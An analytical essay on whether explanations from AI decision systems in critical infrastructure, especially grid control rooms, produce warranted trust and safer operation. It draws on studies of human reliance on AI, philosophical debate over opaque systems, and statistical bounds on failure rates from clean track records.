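# Explainability, trust and safety in AI decision systems for critical infrastructure

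## The claim that explanations bring trust and trust brings safety

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure endangers many people or stops essential services, such as electricity, transport, water and communications. Operators are the people responsible for these systems while they run, such as dispatchers who keep the flow on each power line within its limit or air traffic controllers who keep aircraft apart.

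A decision system is software that recommends or carries out operating actions. The ones discussed here use machine learning, whereas the automation that helps operators has traditionally relied on control theory and rules written by engineers. *AI in Critical Infrastructure* (Wala, 2024) gives the example of a pump that switches on when the water in a reservoir drops below a certain level. Anyone can read and check that rule. Machine-learning software instead adjusts itself to data, or through trial and error in a simulator, and the result is often a mass of numbers with no rule that a dispatcher could look up.

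The reason for wanting an AI assistant is easiest to see in power grid control. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a proposal for a language-model assistant in grid control rooms, describes operators who move between interfaces, run simulations and interpret the results under time pressure. The number of possible actions adds to the difficulty. Marot, Donnot and colleagues ran a competition for AI agents, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), on a simulated network covering about a third of a standard test grid. Even there, an agent could choose among more than 70,000 separate actions.

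An explanation is information that comes with an output and purports to show why the system produced it. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines explainability as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time.

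### The argument in four steps

Much of the writing on these systems holds that they should explain themselves because explanations create trust and trust makes operation safer. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Operators do not trust a decision system whose workings they cannot see.
2. If the system explains its outputs, operators come to trust it.
3. Operators use the systems they trust.
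4. When operators use these systems, the infrastructure runs more safely.

So explanations make infrastructure safer.

Writers tend to state only part of the claim that explanations bring trust and trust brings safety, and leave the rest implied. Wala comes close to stating all of it. Wala calls transparency "crucial for operational trust and compliance with legal standards". Operators can verify and understand the actions of a readable model, "which fosters trust", and Wala adds that the right choice of model helps to "ensure safe, reliable, and legally accountable AI implementation". *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues from grid companies, a railway and several universities, puts more emphasis on trust. It calls trust "a cornerstone of decision-making frameworks in critical infrastructures" and offers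 a framework that "prioritizes transparency, trust, and accountability" to support "safer and more effective decision-making".

Both papers are conceptual. Wala compares types of model, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply their framework to GridOptions, a tool already used in a grid control room. Neither paper measures how much operators trust an AI system, or whether fewer things go wrong when they do. Both papers assume that explanations bring trust and that trust brings safety, as does much other work.

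More sources assert the link from trust to use than any other. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced one of the best-known explanation methods, starts from the observation that people will not use a model they do not trust. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) says of facility managers: "An operator who does not trust a system will disable it." Marot and colleagues describe missing trust as a barrier to putting AI agents into grid control. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, finds that authors repeatedly tie the adoption of AI-driven robots to transparency and operator trust.

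The field does not agree on how far explanations build trust. Soelberg's project poster, *Towards a philosophy of explainable artificial intelligence*, has the heading "Explainability engenders trust", but the text below it presents explainability as only part of what wins trust. EASA lists building the end user's trust among the reasons for explanations, along with helping users anticipate and understand what the system does. Marot and colleagues hold that trust needs credibility, reliability and a kind of familiarity they call intimacy, and that explaining a proposed action mainly raises credibility. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) calls explainability necessary for AI in grid security but "not sufficient for operational trust".

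Almost nobody argues for the last link, from use to safety. The building paper comes closest when it points out that a disabled AI delivers no value, however well it did in evaluation. But a system that stays on and gives bad advice can leave the operator worse off than having no system.

### An overloaded line

In a hypothetical case, an operator in a transmission control room sees that a line with a limit of 400 megawatts is carrying 440. If nothing changes, the line will disconnect itself in about fifteen minutes, as lines do in the simulated grid of Marot and colleagues, and its load will shift onto neighbouring lines. Some of those may then overload and disconnect too, starting a cascade that can end in a large blackout.

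A decision system recommends a switching action that reconfigures one substation so that part of the flow takes a southern route. It also shows an explanation, a short list of the measurements that counted most, with high wind output in the north at the top. The operator can accept the recommendation or look for another remedy, such as having a power plant produce less, which costs more than switching. The operator can also test the switch in a simulator first, which takes up some of the fifteen minutes available.

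### Who acts

In this example the system advises and the human does everything else. The system could instead carry out the switch unless the operator vetoes it, or act alone, with the operator learning of the switch afterwards or not at all.

These roles come from a long line of work on automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". EASA's levels roughly match the three roles. At Level 1, the human makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system may select and carry out actions, while the human oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority. A draft from EASA (2026) extends the agency's guidance to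 Level 3, where the human may be elsewhere or absent. Leyli-abadi and colleagues define the middle category differently. In their joint mode, human and AI can each observe, decide and act, so they must keep each other informed of who is doing what.

Regulators and security agencies remain wary of AI in more autonomous roles. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, tells infrastructure owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

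The system's role matters to the argument because it determines which decisions an operator's trust can affect. When the system advises, trust affects whether the operator accepts each recommendation. When it acts alone, nobody accepts or rejects each switching action, so trust instead affects someone's earlier decision to turn the system on and leave it on.

### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read the model itself. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and an operator can follow the branches from the first question to the answer. A generalized additive model, or GAM, computes its output as a sum of curves, one for each input:

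prediction = f₁(temperature) + f₂(time of day) + f₃(past use)

Wala offers roughly this model for forecasting water demand. Plotting each curve shows exactly what its input contributes.

Wala prefers such models for infrastructure but grants that they generally do worse than opaque ones on highly complex tasks. How much worse is disputed. Wala cites a comparison by Zschech and colleagues in which GAMs did better on five of twelve datasets and the differences were tiny. But those were ordinary prediction tasks, which are very different from choosing among 70,000 switching actions.

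For opaque models, developers add an explanation afterwards. The table lists the main kinds of explanation and what each might show the operator of the overloaded line.

| Kind | How it works | What the operator might see |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, a feature attribution | Averages how much each input changes the output, over all combinations of the other inputs | "Northern wind +0.41, line out for maintenance +0.22, city demand −0.05" |
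| LIME, a feature attribution | Alters the input slightly many times, records the outputs and fits a simple formula to them | The few measurements that weigh most in this situation |
| Heat map | Colours each part of the input by its influence on the output | A grid diagram with two substations in red |
| Counterfactual | Finds a small change to the input that would have changed the output | "With 30 megawatts less wind: no switch" |
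| Written reasoning | A language model sets out reasons in sentences | "The southern route has room for the extra flow" |

Systems that don't use machine learning can also be opaque. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) proposes counterfactuals for conventional grid optimisation, whose models have grown so large that their solutions are hard to explain.

Explanations from outside the model raise a difficulty that readable models avoid: they may be wrong about the model. A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output; an unfaithful one only sounds plausible. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, shows where the gap comes from. Call the opaque model f and the case at hand x. LIME looks through a family G of simple models for the one that minimises

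L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how poorly the simple model g approximates f, with πₓ giving the most weight to cases close to x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The operator therefore reads a description of g, which approximates f near one grid state but may not do so anywhere else. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if f is highly nonlinear even close to x, there may be no faithful explanation among their simple formulas. They suggest estimating the fit and showing that estimate to the user.

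Written reasoning is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but fluent writing is not evidence that it reflects how the system made its decision. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narratives that "merely rationalize an outcome" from explanations that supply testable evidence of why the system behaved as it did. If a system explains its choice by stating "The southern route has room", the operator can check whether that is true, but this would not show that the system chose the route for that reason.

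### Trust, reliance and safety

Trust here means an operator's willingness to depend on the system where a mistake would do harm. Marot and colleagues similarly describe a human who accepts vulnerability to the agent's actions. Reliance means acting on the system's output. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, they have to be measured differently. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people judging possible cyberattacks on drones, measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by logging each participant's decision before and after using the interface.

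An operator who distrusts the recommended switch may still accept it because time is short and there is no other plan. Another may trust the system completely and still not act, because company rules require a second signature.

Reliance can also go wrong in two ways. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, case by case. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, warns of both over-trust and under-trust. The four-step argument addresses only under-trust, because it treats trust as something to increase and does not require it to be warranted, meaning that the system deserves it.

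Engineers commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, as Al-Refai and colleagues note, and CISA adopts a standard definition of risk that combines how probable an event is with how bad its consequences would be. By these definitions, a decision system makes a grid safer if blackouts and injuries are less frequent or less severe with it than without it. Cheaper operation and wide adoption do not count as improvements in safety.

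### Where each link can fail

Each of the four links can fail while the others hold. For example, operators may not distrust a system just because they cannot see how it works. The operator of the overloaded line may have seen the system give two hundred good recommendations without explanation, and may trust it because of that record. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of tools for cybersecurity analysts, holds that opaque decisions invite either too much trust or too little.

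An explanation can also lower trust, for example when the list beside the recommendation gives the most weight to a sensor that the operator knows is broken. Ribeiro and colleagues report a real case in which a text classifier distinguished writing about Christianity from writing about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. The explanation was useful because it gave people a good reason to trust the classifier less.

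An operator who trusts the system may still not act on its advice, as when the operator is waiting for a second signature. Acting on the advice may also fail to make the grid safer. The switch may relieve the line but overload another one further south, which the operator would have seen in a simulation but did not run one because they trusted the system. A survey in which dispatchers say they prefer systems that explain themselves would be evidence only about the second link. It would not show whether dispatchers follow the advice, or whether the power stays on when they do.

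## Warranted trust and mere confidence

An operator may trust a decision system because it performs well, or because of a polished screen, a persuasive vendor or a general habit of believing machines. Operators can give the same score on a trust questionnaire in all of these cases. The source of trust matters for safety because only trust that comes from good performance would fall if the system got worse.

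### Trust caused by trustworthiness

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines the difference between warranted and unwarranted trust. A system is trustworthy if it can do what the user relies on it to do. The user's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does. Mere confidence is unwarranted trust by this definition, because the user would feel it whether or not the system was trustworthy.

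Their main example is a user who trusts a system because of its attractive interface. Attractive interfaces and accurate models tend to go together because a company with a large budget can pay for both, but the interface doesn't make the model accurate. If the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, the user would trust the system as much as before. They cite a medical tool whose interface raised doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

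Trust can therefore be unwarranted even when the system is excellent. A user who trusts a system because its interface is attractive may never come to harm, but only by luck, since the next software update could make the system unreliable and leave the interface unchanged.

Under this definition, researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust the system, changing how good it actually is, and measuring trust again. They might handicap the system, improve it or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes with the system's quality, the more of it was warranted.

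Few studies check whether the trust they measure is warranted. In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) complains that most of them show people an explanation, ask them to rate their trust and count a higher rating as a success. Miller argues that the result is meaningless unless we know whether the model deserved more trust. A good explanation should lower trust in a model that is worse than people believed. Miller recommends a design in which participants get to know two agents, one of which the researchers have secretly made worse, for example by adding random noise. Participants then choose which agent should handle a series of new tasks, without seeing its answers first. If people who saw a certain kind of explanation pick the better agent more often, the explanation has helped them judge which agent to trust.

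This test is difficult to run on infrastructure. Nobody should secretly degrade a system that is advising on a live grid, so the test has to take place in a simulator, where errors cause no real outages. But Jacovi and colleagues hold that there is no trust where the user perceives no risk. Miller's partial remedy is to give participants something to lose and make sure they know it.

### Trusted to do what?

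Jacovi and colleagues also argue that people always trust a system to do something in particular. They call this a contract, which may be a written specification or only a shared expectation. They quote Robert Hoffman, who trusts a word processor with short documents but expects it to crash on long ones full of images. It would make no sense to give his trust a single score, because it depends on the document.

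Miller gives an example from air traffic control. A contract might require software to calculate possible collisions correctly and to finish within a set time. A controller could reasonably trust the software to do one but doubt that it will do the other.

For the overloaded line, the contract might be that the recommended switch brings the flow below 400 megawatts without overloading any other line. The operator might trust the system to do that on an ordinary day but not when three lines are out for maintenance, which was rare in its training data. The claim that explanations make operators "trust the system" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what they trust the system to do and under what conditions. A list of influential measurements may support trust that the system uses sensible data without showing whether the southern route can carry the extra flow.

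### Two sources of warranted trust

In the account of Jacovi and colleagues, warranted trust can come from the system's reasoning or from its results.

Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how the system reasons. It has two conditions. The user must understand the system's true reasoning process, and that process must match the user's existing idea of good reasoning. An explanation alone guarantees neither. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but someone who knows nothing about power flow can't judge whether it contains the right questions, and so gains no intrinsic trust from reading it. An explanation that misrepresents the system's reasoning fails the first condition, even if the user follows it well.

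Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, much as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, results from actual use or results on a test set. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. For that trust to be warranted, the system has to be good and the evaluation has to be one that a bad system would fail.

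If the operator has seen two hundred good recommendations and no bad ones, that would be strong evidence of reliability, provided those cases were a random sample of the ones to come. A system that was wrong more than 1.5% of the time would have less than a one in twenty chance of producing such a run. But if all two hundred came from calm autumn weeks, they would be little evidence of how the system will perform in a January storm. This problem is worse in infrastructure because the situations in which a wrong action could start a cascade are rare, so a record contains few of them.

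Philosophers dispute whether a good record is enough when nobody can see how a system reasons.

### How much trust, and how much checking

A system's trustworthiness can cause a user to trust it too much. For example, a small increase in its reliability might cause a large and excessive increase in the user's trust. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, raise this point against Jacovi and colleagues' definition. They therefore require trust to be justified as well as warranted, so the user must have good grounds for believing the system is reliable. Their example of trust that is warranted but not justified is a physician who stops checking a medical AI's outputs because a new feature displays summary statistics about its training data.

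In their account, trusting a system also means relying on it with little or no monitoring. An explanation fosters good trust only if it justifies the belief that the system is reliable and that belief leads the user to monitor it less.

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations justify a user's trust in an AI. They argue that ordinary testing establishes reliability without explanations, and that people who use an explanation to check an output are monitoring the system, which is the opposite of trusting it. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion and looks at a heat map of the image. The heat map shows that the pixels that most influenced the AI lie far from the lesion, so the dermatologist overrules it. The explanation makes the dermatologist and the AI more reliable as a pair, though not the AI alone, which gives the patient a reason to trust the pair.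 The result is an apparent paradox, in which the public can trust AI only if it can trust some users not to trust AI completely.

This conclusion depends heavily on defining trust as the absence of monitoring. A dispatcher might simulate every recommended switch when there is time and go ahead without a simulation when there isn't. That dispatcher still monitors the system, but is willing to depend on it where a mistake would do harm. The point about the operator and the system as a pair doesn't need this definition, because households care whether they have power, and that depends on both together.

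### Building for trustworthiness

If trust is only worth having when the system deserves it, developers might do better to make the system trustworthy than to try to increase trust directly. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) recommend this to software engineers in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*. They had noticed that many papers treat explanations as a way to raise trust, although several experiments had found that explanations had no effect on trust or lowered it.

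Kästner and colleagues call a system trustworthy to a person in some context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. Jacovi and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a property of the system alone, but under this definition the same cancer detector can be trustworthy to the engineer who built it and not to an oncologist who knows nothing about it. A vendor who gave dispatchers full test results for a grid assistant would make it more trustworthy to them without changing its code. Accurate explanations can do the same, and Kästner and colleagues see this as their role.

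They give three reasons for putting trustworthiness first. Designers can control trustworthiness much better than trust, which also depends on advertising, colleagues' opinions and users' past experience. An untrustworthy system does more damage than a trustworthy one that people ignore. Trust in a trustworthy system should last, because experience will confirm it.

The argument from lasting trust is weaker for infrastructure than for a navigation app. A driver finds out within minutes that a route was wrong, but a grid assistant that fails only in rare storms could give operators years of good experience before its first failure. The other two reasons are stronger. A trustworthy system can't prevent blackouts if nobody uses it, and Kästner and colleagues agree that a system would ideally be both trustworthy and trusted. They claim only that developers should make it trustworthy first.

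*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) similarly advises researchers to measure whether an explanation helps people do a task, because explanations designed to maximise trust may mislead them. It observes that people who favour trust as a measure tend to want others to adopt their models.

### When distrust is the right response

Jacovi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to distrust, which they consider warranted when it results from the system's inability to keep a contract. They see such distrust as useful because it lets people benefit from an imperfect system by avoiding it where it fails.

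In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) use "healthy distrust" to mean a justified, careful stance towards the way an organisation uses AI. This stance can be appropriate even when the system meets every technical requirement. They imagine an insurer that uses a certified system to estimate people's risk of illness and set their premiums. The customers have reason to be wary, since the insurer profits if the estimates are too high. A dispatcher could feel a similar unease about an assistant that management bought mainly to cut the number of people on shift.

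In this account, trust and distrust can coexist. It is appropriate to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and to distrust it with other tasks. Paaßen and colleagues also suggest that human oversight may need some distrust, because overseers who don't expect failures have no reason to step in.

Healthy distrust differs from mere suspicion because it rests on something else that the person trusts. A physician who doubts an AI's diagnosis trusts their own experience with that disease. Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes distrust a limited safeguard. Newcomers lack such experience, and workplace rules may force people to follow outputs they doubt. They also concede that distrust can keep people from using systems that would help. They think the delay is usually worth it, but their examples concern discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. In a control room, delay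 has physical consequences. If the operator of the overloaded line hesitates for fifteen minutes over a good recommendation, the line disconnects.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Researchers often say that trust should be calibrated. They can mean either that average trust should match average reliability, or that the operator should be able to tell good outputs from bad ones.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An operator who knows this accepts 90 at random. The acceptance rate matches the system's reliability, but each recommendation has a 90% chance of being accepted whether it is right or wrong. On average, the operator therefore accepts 81 of the 90 right ones and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. The table compares this operator with three others.

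| Operator | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts a random 90 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Accepts 90 and catches six wrong ones | 86 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Accepts exactly the right ones | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Three of these operators accept 90 recommendations, and a study that recorded only acceptance rates could not tell them apart.

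Rejecting a system's recommendations at random is never the best policy. If the system is 90% reliable, every ten random rejections prevent, on average, one wrong action and nine right ones. This is better than accepting everything only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, and in that case rejecting everything would be better still. Knowing the system's overall reliability helps an operator decide whether to use it at all, but to catch its errors, the operator needs information about the individual case.

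Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, mathematically divide the performance that people lose into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the other from following it in the wrong cases.

The distinction also applies to a system's own confidence scores. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses "calibration" only for how well confidence scores match the average error rate, and "discrimination" for how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If a system attached "90% sure" to all 100 of its recommendations and 90 were right, it would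 have perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. According to the paper, calibration and discrimination are only weakly correlated for many confidence scores.

Neither meaning of "calibrated" is the same as "warranted". Ferrario and Loi point out that trust can be at the right level without being warranted. An operator who gives every new tool about 90% trust will have the right level of trust in one that happens to be 90% reliable, but will still give it 90% after an update lowers its reliability to 70%. The account of Jacovi and colleagues does cover telling good outputs from bad. They argue that trusting a model to be correct means trusting that one can recognise the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They imagine a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose explanation shows which kinds of case it tends to get right. Users can then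 trust it on those cases, although its overall accuracy has not changed.

### How well confidence follows accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how people respond to learning a model's accuracy. The study recruited 1,994 people online to make predictions about forty speed dates. They read about a couple, predicted whether one of them would want to see the other again, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own.

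The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy, and told each of the others that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. But they chose forty dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so everyone saw identical advice, which was right 80% of the time in the first half of the experiment.

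Participants followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was higher. The original paper shows the agreement rates only as a bar chart, but Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, puts them at 81% for a stated accuracy of 95% and 75% for a stated accuracy of 60%.

People's confidence failed to match the model's reliability in two ways. First, the advice was equally good in both groups, so the six-point difference in agreement came entirely from what people had been told about it. Believing the stated accuracy was reasonable, since they had little other information, but that figure described the model's performance on other cases. Second, a 35-point drop in stated accuracy lowered agreement by only six points, partly because agreement includes cases in which people had already made the same prediction as the model. But stated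 accuracy also explained only about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it.

Halfway through, participants learned how many predictions they and the model had got right. After that, stated accuracy mattered much less. In a further experiment with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues varied the model's observed accuracy, so that it was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first twenty dates. Everyone then saw the same predictions for the next twenty. This is close to Jacovi and colleagues' test, and trust did follow performance. By Buijsman's figures, agreement settled at around 75% when the model had been right 55% of the time and 85–90% when it had always been right. So at least some of the trust was warranted, but a 45-point difference in accuracy changed agreement by at most about 15 points.

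The participants were laypeople judging strangers' speed dates, and dispatchers know far more about grids than these participants knew about speed dating. Yin and colleagues warn against applying the results to experts or to decisions with very high stakes. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, but those stakes are far lower than the risk of a blackout.

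*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who get no information about a model's performance rely on it more if it agrees with them where they feel confident. This is risky if the person and the model share blind spots, as they might if the model learned from operators' past decisions. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected trust more than the confidence it displayed for each prediction, even though only the latter might have helped people spot individual errors.

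More information can also raise trust regardless of whether it is warranted. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), details about a system's training data, design and performance led people to follow its recommendations more often, whether or not these were correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with that of people who read the answers and accompanying explanations. The people's confidence matched the answers' accuracy much less closely than the models' did, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people were overconfident.

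People also err by trusting an AI too little. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When participants disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. They got 53.9% correct, slightly below the 55.5% of a group without AI.

A study by Dell'Acqua, which Buijsman also reports, poses the most troubling challenge to the view that warranted trust is enough. It gave 181 professional recruiters an AI assistant for judging 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose assistant was 85% accurate made worse decisions than those whose assistant was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less of the material. The study measured effort, not trust, but the recruiters were responding to a real difference in quality. They had good reason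 to rely on the better assistant but relied on it too much to catch its mistakes.

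## Whether warranted trust requires an explanation

An operator who has seen a system make two hundred good recommendations has some reason to trust it. In 2025, three philosophers debated in the journal *Philosophy and Technology* whether such a record can ever be enough to warrant trust when nobody can explain how the system reaches its recommendations.

### Baron, Fan and Robertson

In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) disputes the common claim that trust in AI requires explainability. Baron argues that some kinds of trust plausibly do require an explanation, but that these are the wrong kinds to have towards AI, and that the kinds that suit AI don't require one.

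In the Philosopher's Zone radio interview *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron called these kinds strong and moderate. Strong trust includes an expectation of goodwill or moral commitment. Someone who leaves a cat with a neighbour may trust the neighbour to feel obliged to look after it, but that trust is reasonable only if the owner knows something about why the neighbour acts as they do. Baron thinks trusting current AI systems in this way would be a mistake because they have no goodwill.

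Moderate trust requires less. In one version, a person relies on a thing without repeatedly questioning whether they should. In another, the person gives it authority to decide on their behalf, as one might give a lawyer power of attorney, and expects it to work as its makers promised. The makers are to blame if it fails.

Baron's argument also needs the premise that a good enough record can justify moderate trust without an explanation. Baron imagines someone who finds an alien device that recommends recipes. Over time, its owner learns that the recipes are reliably good. Nobody could explain the device even in principle, but relying on it seems reasonable. People can also measure a medical AI's accuracy without knowing how it works, by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases that patients turn out to have. Baron accepts that explanations make it easier to rely on a system and denies only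 that they are necessary.

The recipe device is an easy case because its owner finds out at dinner whether each recipe was good, a bad one does little harm, and conditions change little from one dinner to the next. A grid assistant, by contrast, makes its most important recommendations in conditions that its operators have rarely seen, and a single bad recommendation could black out a region.

Baron also says people may stop questioning a system for practical reasons, since constant questioning gets in the way of using it. That may be sensible, but it isn't warranted trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it, because questioning a bad system would be just as inconvenient. Buijsman argues that even if trust doesn't require explanations, there may be other reasons to demand them.

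Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that these systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. If so, a longer track record wouldn't make them appropriate. This conclusion depends on a premise about something a track record can never supply. Philosophers writing about AI in science offer two candidates.

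Koskinen argues that trust is possible only between agents who can take responsibility for what they do. Since AI applications can't, scientists can only rely on them, and this reliance is "blind" because the applications are opaque. The point about responsibility gives no reason to want explanations, because it also applies to a decision tree that anyone can read. The point about blindness does concern opacity, but Peters (2024) disputes it in *Living with Uncertainty*. He thinks people can take appropriate responsibility for a system without knowing its inner workings, and points out that human minds are opaque too. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which discusses military AI, likewise observes that we trust other people in every sense of the word although they are "fundamentally opaque".

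An exam of a few dozen questions reveals more about a trainee dispatcher than about a neural network, because examiners know roughly which human abilities go together and how people tend to fail. Neural networks can fail in stranger ways. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, cite adversarial inputs, where a change that a person might not notice drastically alters the output.

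The other candidate is Duede's (2022) claim that past reliability alone cannot justify scientists in relying on deep learning, which is machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. This claim is a direct objection to the premise that Baron's recipe device is meant to support.

Robertson concludes that Baron's case is stronger than Fan holds, but states Baron's claim conditionally, saying that we can trust unexplainable systems "given a sound inductive basis". One can accept that claim and still doubt that any grid assistant has such a basis. For infrastructure, much of the dispute is therefore about how much evidence a system's record provides, which is largely a statistical question.

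### Reliability without opening the box

Computational reliabilism is a theory of how people can be justified in believing the output of an opaque system. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied it to medical AI. Its main claim is that a belief is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it. Durán (2025) calls an algorithm reliable if people have specified, coded, used and maintained it with the help of reliability indicators. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe three types of indicator. The table also shows what each might mean for a grid assistant.

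| Indicator | What counts | For a grid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Sound design, code and data, low error rates, and tests suited to the purpose | Simulator tests on situations that were not in the training data |
| Scientific practice | Use of established theories and principles in the algorithm or its data | Agreement with the physics of power flow |
| Acceptance after debate | Scrutiny by other experts, independent testing and replication | Review by other grid companies and the regulator |

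Durán and Pozzi use BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that suggested baricitinib for treating COVID-19, to illustrate the value of debate. Without needing to look inside the system, other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients.

Reliabilists don't require an explanation of how a system works, partly because they doubt that one would settle whether to trust it. An opaque system usually needs a second program to explain it. Durán and Pozzi point out that this program might be biased or miss something important, so it needs justification too. A third program could explain the second, but it would raise the same doubt. Either someone accepts one of these explanatory programs without justification, or the series continues until it reaches a program simple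 enough for people to inspect, by which point there would be too many layers for the exercise to be useful.

This regress is a weaker objection than it appears. It doesn't affect models that people can read directly, such as the sum of curves Wala proposes for water demand, because they need no second program to explain them. And if a good record can justify relying on an opaque system, it can also justify relying on an opaque explainer, provided someone has tested the explainer on models whose workings are known.

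Durán and Pozzi's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that knowing why a system gave an output doesn't show that the output is right. A program may classify a mole as melanoma because the mole is asymmetrical and wider than six millimetres, but a patient who learns this still doesn't know whether those are good reasons or whether the diagnosis is correct.

Durán and Pozzi acknowledge that reliabilism has its own difficulties. People rarely have all the relevant indicators, so they may give too much weight to the few they have. A system can also make occasional errors and still count as reliable. For example, a medical AI might usually agree with oncologists but tell one patient with cancer that they are healthy. It is unclear whether doctors are then entitled to rely on it as before.

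This second difficulty is severe for infrastructure. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that consistently gives outputs of scientific value "more often than not". A grid assistant could meet that definition and still cause a blackout every month. Control room operators need to know how often the system makes dangerous errors, and its record can provide surprisingly little evidence of that.

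### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on each recommendation, and that the recommendations are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failures in n recommendations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

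p ≈ 3/n

For two hundred recommendations, this gives the figure of 1.5% mentioned earlier.

If a grid assistant makes ten recommendations a day for a year, 3,650 in all, and none of them fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,650, or about 0.08%. A system with that failure rate would still make about three bad recommendations in the next year. However long the clean record, a system at the bound would fail about three times over the next period of equal length. A single failure in the record would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

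The bound is much higher for the situations that matter most. Suppose that only 12 of the 3,650 recommendations came during storms, with several lines out of service. For these 12, the exact bound is 22%, so the record is still consistent with the assistant failing in one storm case out of five. The table shows how long it would take to lower this bound if 12 such cases occur each year.

| Storm recommendations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Years needed |
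|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 |

Even these figures are optimistic. Ten recommendations during the same storm are hardly independent, since they concern nearly the same grid and weather, and may provide little more evidence than one. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If an operator rejects a recommendation, people may never learn whether it would have worked.

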